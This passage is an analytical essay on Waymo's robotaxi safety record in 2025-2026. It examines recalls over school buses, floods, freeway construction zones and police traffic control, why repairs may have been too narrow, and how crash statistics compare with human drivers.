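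More violations followed in January 2026. On the 12th, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on the 14th involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when every affected car already had the repair. Austin and Atlanta had together reported 25 incidents by about that date. If NHTSA counted all 25, its total must include more than 20 from after the repair.

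The update may still have helped. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between late 2025 and February 2026, so violations per mile could have fallen while the total kept rising. The total also includes different kinds of failure. An update that stopped cars from setting off too early could not have prevented the assistant's mistake on 12 January.

The Austin district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, but Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article reporting that the attempt did not work. He takes this as a warning that retraining may fail even when everyone knows which situation the software handles badly. The training may instead have failed because it addressed the wrong problem. The cars affected by the August release had already detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, so more examples of what a school bus looks like would have done little to help.

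### Flooded roads

When a Waymo car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, its software detected the water but responded too mildly, so better sensors would not have helped. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow down for an impassable flooded lane without stopping.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May without correcting this response. It relied on the temporary weather limits it had introduced on the day of the incident. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that repair.

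Limits of this kind work only if the company knows in time where a road will flood. Otherwise, the cars meet the flood with the same software as before. On 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced the limits, flash floods caught several of its cars in Atlanta. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that one car had to be recovered and that, according to Waymo, the water delayed a handful of others. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas.

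Waymo's cars at least stopped during San Francisco's November floods. This is weak evidence that Waymo had fixed the April failure, because the cars were on city streets and the recall concerns faster roads.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into freeway roadworks, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Road agencies had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

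On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that on one such ride the car sped up among construction signs and lights, and police chased it. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

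Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the Phoenix restart to 29 July. The dates may differ because Waymo sent cars back to freeways before it let passengers ride in them there. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded its service area in California in August.

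The failures recurred in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), relaying Waymo's report to NHTSA, lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that this happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

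Waymo had 13 known incidents in the 38 days up to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. The rate per freeway closure may still have fallen, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn, but it has not said how many closures they passed. The count includes no incidents from July, August or September. The repair may have worked until a later release undid it, or Waymo may have driven little on freeways that summer.

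### Police directing traffic

On 6 November, the Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind a rolling road block on Interstate 280 so that a crew could clear debris. Several officers had to block a Waymo taxi with their cars before it stayed behind the road block. The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rules adopted in April allowed the DMV to restrict part of a driverless service and leave the rest running. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

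On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls it had filed the day before. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other covers junctions where officers direct traffic by hand, and stems from a collision on 8 May. A Waymo car had stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

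The software recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. A driver told to wait should keep waiting until somebody signals otherwise, even if a truck blocks the view. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded the woman's past positions.

Waymo began sending out the correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, the day of the rolling road block. The correction was for hand signals at junctions, not for a patrol car weaving across a freeway. The June update was more relevant because it improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's report, this improvement applied only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Neither repair was aimed at a road block for debris on an otherwise open freeway.

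### How rare the situations were

Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. In May, it had said its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 incidents in 38 days amount to one for every 29,000 passes.

This figure probably makes the freeway problem look much smaller than it was, because Waymo's total appears to include passes on city streets, while all 13 incidents happened on freeways. Waymo has not published the share of passes that were on freeways. If it was one in a hundred, the cars would have failed about once in every 290 freeway passes.

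The incidents also came in groups, with 18 of the 24 in the spring and autumn happening on four days (19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November). Cars running the same software tend to misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas human drivers may misread it in different ways. An unusual layout that any one car rarely meets could therefore mislead every car that reaches it, until the company closes that stretch of road to its fleet. For the same reason, the 24 incidents may represent far fewer kinds of situation.

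On 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). He said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the failures a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness in a system that is working as designed. He asked developers to make these failures a priority and to meet the agency by the end of the month.

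Morrison gave no figures and named no company, but he is surely right that emergency scenes are common in a large city. They can still count as edge cases if a system handles them badly. But a developer can hardly blame a failure involving school buses, cones or flashing lights on a shortage of examples, because its cars encounter them every day.

For the same reason, these four sequences are weak evidence of a heavy tail. They mostly involve common kinds of situation, which a large fleet should find quickly. Waymo's record is better evidence against the assumption, made in the calculation with worlds A and B, that every repair works. If each repair had only an even chance of working, about 3% of the kinds of surprise in world A would remain after five attempts at each. The developer would still eventually fix them, but many kinds would first cause several failures on public roads.

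### Repairs that were too narrow

Waymo's own reports are the best evidence for the explanation that its repairs were too narrow. The school-bus update fixed one cause of cars setting off early, and the June improvement for emergency vehicles depended on the car detecting a possible construction zone.

A narrow repair is quicker to test than a broad one and less likely to disturb behaviour that already works. A rule against passing any police car with its lights on would have kept the Interstate 280 taxi back, but it would also have made other self-driving cars stop in traffic behind every such car parked on the shoulder.

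Changing priorities can also fail when recognition is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fast car is approaching from behind and the planner assigns a penalty of 6 to staying in the open lane. The penalty for moving between the cones into the next lane is the penalty for entering a closed lane multiplied by the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. The planner picks the option with the lower penalty.

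| Penalty for entering a closed lane | 90% sure it is closed | 20% sure | 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cost 4.5, enters | Cost 1, enters | Cost 0.5, enters |
| 20 | Cost 18, stays out | Cost 4, enters | Cost 2, enters |
| 100 | Cost 90, stays out | Cost 20, stays out | Cost 10, stays out |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 corrects the cars that recognise the closure, but those that barely recognise it still drive in. A penalty of 100 keeps them out too, but it also stops a car from moving over when the lane is probably open, so one stray cone keeps it in front of the fast car. Waymo's June update changed both priorities and recognition, which was the right approach in principle, but the autumn incidents suggest that at least one of the two still fell short.

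### Learned behaviour, new releases and growth

Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to remove. This fits the failure of the training attempt in Austin, but it fits the original school-bus defect less well. Waymo's engineers found the cause of that defect within weeks and could describe it as a conflict between a prediction and a priority, which would be much harder in an end-to-end model. NHTSA's recall query is meant to identify what caused the later violations, and its findings could support or weaken Koopman's explanation.

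The school-bus report also suggests that a repair might not last simply because the company keeps changing the software around it. The August release made a harmless feature dangerous. Developers can guard against this by keeping every past failure as a test and running all the tests on each new release. That would catch a failure that returned, but it would not have caught the school-bus defect the first time unless someone had already written a test in which a car had to stay behind a bus for a full minute.

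A growing fleet can have more failures in total even as its software improves. Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A repair that removed two-thirds of the failures per mile would leave the total unchanged if mileage tripled.

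Unfamiliar roads in new cities explain little of this record. The violation of 1 December happened in a school district that had already reported 19 others. The Burlingame closure was in the Bay Area, where seven cars had driven into construction zones in May. Growth can explain why the totals stayed high, but not why cars with new software failed in the same places as before.

Waymo described its two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company also stresses that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Its willingness to recall vehicles before anyone is hurt counts in its favour, but a recall filing shows only that Waymo has acknowledged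 a problem. The DMV complained that the problem came back after Waymo had acted on it.

### Repairs that may have held

The repair most likely to have worked is the one for school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing them since March 2026. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, it received 12 that it linked to the defect, or about five every three weeks. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and 9 November 2026, allowing for the summer holidays. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have received about 33 citations in that time, so luck is very unlikely to explain why it received none.

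A lower rate is still possible. If the true rate were one citation every seven weeks, Waymo would have about a 6% chance of going 20 weeks without one. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because someone has to record the violation and the police have to act on it. Even so, Waymo's cars have probably improved a great deal around school buses. Violations continued after November 2025, so the first update was not enough, and the improvement seems to have taken several attempts.

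Another repair that may have held dates from 2025, when Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). The recalls over buses, floods, closed lanes and hand signals were for other failures, which is weak evidence that this repair lasted. It is too early to tell whether the hand-signal update will hold.

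Successful repairs are harder to find in public records than failed ones. A car that waits for a school bus doesn't lead to a citation, recall or news report, and a company can fix many small faults in routine updates without announcing them. Public records therefore show that some important repairs failed, but not what share of all repairs did.

The evidence also covers Waymo much more than its rivals. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That count isn't adjusted for how far each company drove, so it can't show which is safer. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, too soon for any record of repairs. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry,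 2026) mentions a failure of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan that raised similar questions about unexpected risks. These cases suggest that other companies have trouble too, but they don't show whether those companies' repairs last longer than Waymo's.

### How Waymo could show that the next repair works

California will keep its freeway ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. One way to judge the evidence is to count the freeway closures the cars handle correctly. If they wrongly entered one closure in every 1,000, they would have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 without a mistake, so a clean record over 3,000 closures would be good evidence that the true rate was lower.

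The closures would have to differ. If the same software passes one layout of cones 100 times, the last 99 passes add little evidence, so 3,000 passes through 30 closures would be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. Test drivers would also have to let the car make its own decision and take over only when it began to enter the closed lane. Otherwise, nobody could tell what the car would have done.

The DMV could also check directly whether a repair works in situations that weren't used to develop it. Waymo's engineers would develop the new software using road closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area, then test it on layouts in Los Angeles and Miami that they had not seen. The Highway Patrol could stage several versions of a police road block on a closed road, with one patrol car or three, by day and by night, without telling Waymo in advance which versions it would use.

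## Whether rare failures outweigh everyday safety

Waymo defends its record mainly by saying that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. If that is true, a city could tolerate some failures at road closures and still have fewer people injured overall. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts American road deaths at 39,254 in 2024 and about 6.7% fewer in 2025.

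Waiting for better software can also cause harm. Waymo cites a model by RAND, an American research organisation, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model assumes that the early cars are at least slightly safer, which crash data must still confirm.

Everyday safety is a better argument for keeping a whole service running than for tolerating a particular known failure, because a company can often fix the failure, or keep its cars away from situations that cause it, without withdrawing the service. For instance, Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so California's freeway ban doesn't reduce the safety benefit measured in that comparison.

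### Waymo's figures

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The 94% figure that newspapers quoted over the summer comes from an earlier edition, based on 220 million miles up to March (Waymo, 2026). All these figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

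| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

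Waymo takes human drivers' crash rates from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

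The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

Waymo produced these totals itself, although its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman objects that such totals can serve as public relations and make edge cases seem less important. Other critics quoted there say the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works, because it compares cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers.

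The age of human-driven cars seems to explain little of Waymo's safety advantage. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, close to the 92% reduction against cars of all ages. The effect of distracted drivers is harder to measure. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

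### An independent comparison

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This filter matters because robotaxi companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore.

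IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

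Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes rather than all reportable ones. Its weighting towards busy districts and the later miles in its data may explain some of the gap. There does seem to be a reduction, but its size depends on which crashes the researchers count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

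### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to compare them. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than:

upper bound = 3 / n

RAND made this calculation well known in 2016. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would need about 294 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in the spring, so they would have passed that distance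 in August.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In Dallas, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

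With three deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.8, and showing a rate below the national 1.02 per 100 million miles would take about 760 million miles. Waymo's cars appear to have caused none of the deaths. If only deaths they caused count, the upper bound for the miles up to June is about 1.1 per 100 million, just above the national rate. Both comparisons are rough because the national rate includes freeways, country roads and lorries. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for one.

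The figures for serious injuries are more informative about the long tail, because they include Waymo's crashes in rare situations even if nobody has identified those situations. On the streets and in the weather that the data cover, the true rate of serious crashes is probably below about 3.2 per 100 million miles, however heavy the tail, compared with 21 for human drivers.

The rule of three can't similarly bound all the kinds of surprise that haven't happened yet, because it applies only to an outcome chosen beforehand, such as a death. In the heavy-tailed world B, new kinds of surprise would keep appearing almost as often as before, even though misapplying the rule after 100 million miles of testing would suggest at most one every 33 million miles.

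### New software and new streets

Both kinds of bound assume that future driving will resemble the driving in the data. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, as researchers did when they evaluated automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. But a new release can be less safe than the one before it, as the August 2025 release was around school buses.

Suppose a release stays in use for a month and covers 17 million miles without a serious crash. The upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 3 / 17, or about 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. That month would be weak evidence that the release was safer than human drivers, and it would provide no useful evidence about deaths. Waymo relies on testing and its safety case, rather than the crash record, for confidence in a new release.

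New cities raise the same difficulty. By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about two over that distance. Even a car no better than a human driver would have had about a 15% chance of such a record. A clean record elsewhere is some reason to expect good results in Atlanta, because most junctions and pedestrians are much the same, but it is weak evidence of how the cars will handle anything particular to the city.

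The comparison does not cover snow, because the five areas get hardly any. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's new taxi, the Ojai, is better equipped for snowy roads, so the company will soon need evidence about driving in snow, which the 271 million mostly dry miles cannot provide. The comparison also does not cover earthquakes or large evacuations, which no company can arrange to practise gradually.

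Waymo replies that its cars encounter drivers running red lights and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles every week, and could not have such low crash rates if they handled difficult situations badly. This is a good argument for dangers that are common across a large fleet, but much weaker for conditions in which the fleet has never driven.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. A CNN investigation published in June 2026 drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos. It found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews (summarised in SFist, 2026). Austin officials said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. One passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater.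 San Francisco police are often called out to stalled cars.

CNN's review was more favorable to Waymo on crashes, finding that its cars were not at fault in most of the about 1,200 crashes the company had reported since January 2025, according to Head Topics' *Waymo*. No crash for which a Waymo car seemed responsible led to an injury classed as serious. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides and that it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers.

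By its own figures, Waymo avoided 55 serious crashes in 271 million miles. Obstruction and stranding would cancel that benefit only if they did as much damage as one serious injury every five million miles, or about one every nine days at the spring's mileage. CNN's findings, as SFist and Head Topics report them, do not suggest harm on that scale. But tracing what a delayed ambulance did to a patient is much harder than counting a crash, and the companies publish no rate of blocked emergency vehicles per mile. Injury statistics also omit the harm to a rider stranded for three hours.

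Some actual crashes are missing as well. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so the car stopped in the right-hand lane. Four drivers went around it. A fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

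Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, so this crash would not count even if the company included freeways. The exclusion is consistent with the data on human drivers, because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. It still favours robotaxis if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that when Waymo's cars contributed, they had nearly always been too cautious. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. However, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than cars with human drivers, which counts against the idea that robotaxis make such crashes more likely by stopping unexpectedly.

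### The same flaw in every car

Margins of error for crash rates are usually calculated as if crashes were independent of each other, which may be wrong for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. A flaw that is rarely triggered but affects many cars at once could cause most of the total harm, even if it never showed up in a long driving record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared flaw kills 25 people at once every two billion miles on average. That is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the current national rate from all causes. Yet a fleet would have an 87% chance of driving 271 million miles without such an event. Waymo's record shows no sign of a flaw like this, but it can't rule one out.

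Shared software also lets a company act on every car at once. After the May incidents in freeway roadworks, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving within a day, according to NHTSA (2026). No authority could impose a similar restriction on everyone who drives while tired. Fleet-wide action is most useful when a flaw first appears in a few cars, which a company can make more likely by releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first. It is least useful when hundreds of cars meet the same condition at once, as in San Francisco's power failure.

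### Fewer crashes per mile, or fewer crashes

Lower crash rates reduce total harm only if robotaxis replace enough human driving. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. It describes the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but those figures amount to a 0.4% increase. Chance alone could easily change an injury total of that size by 50 in either direction, so city totals like these are too noisy to show whether Waymo has helped or done harm.

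It is still reasonable to worry that self-driving cars could increase injury crashes by adding traffic. If Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, every 100 miles they drive must replace at least 18 miles of human driving to avoid a net increase. If they replace fewer, injury crashes rise even if total traffic has barely grown. Waymo misstates this condition when it argues that it would have to increase all driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

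Robotaxis should easily replace 18 miles in 100 when their passengers would otherwise have driven or taken an ordinary taxi. They are less certain to do so when they drive empty or carry passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which are safer still. Waymo gave Streetsblog no evidence that its service gets people out of their own cars.

### How people handle what they have not met before

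A fair comparison sets robotaxis' worst moments against those of real drivers, who also fail. Four drivers got round the driverless taxi stopped in a freeway lane on Route 101, though they had probably never met one there before, but a fifth driver did not. People also pass stopped school buses, as three did in Austin before the Waymo followed, and drive lorries into low bridges despite signs giving the height.

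The crash comparison already includes human failures in strange situations, because the police records cover every reported crash on those roads, whatever the cause. But neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues separate unfamiliar situations from ordinary ones, so their figures can't show whether people or self-driving cars handle the unfamiliar ones better. Waymo's cars could have the same overall advantage even if it came almost entirely from never being drunk, tired or distracted in ordinary traffic, and people were still better at working out what a flagman or a rolling road block requires.

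Incident counts can't settle the question either, because a person who drives between cones into a closed lane and backs out usually leaves no record, while a robotaxi that does the same may end up in a recall report. A fair measure would need the number of encounters as well as the number of mistakes. Road agencies could collect both by putting cameras at lane closures and flooded streets, then counting how many human drivers and robotaxis pass and how many of each go where they shouldn't.
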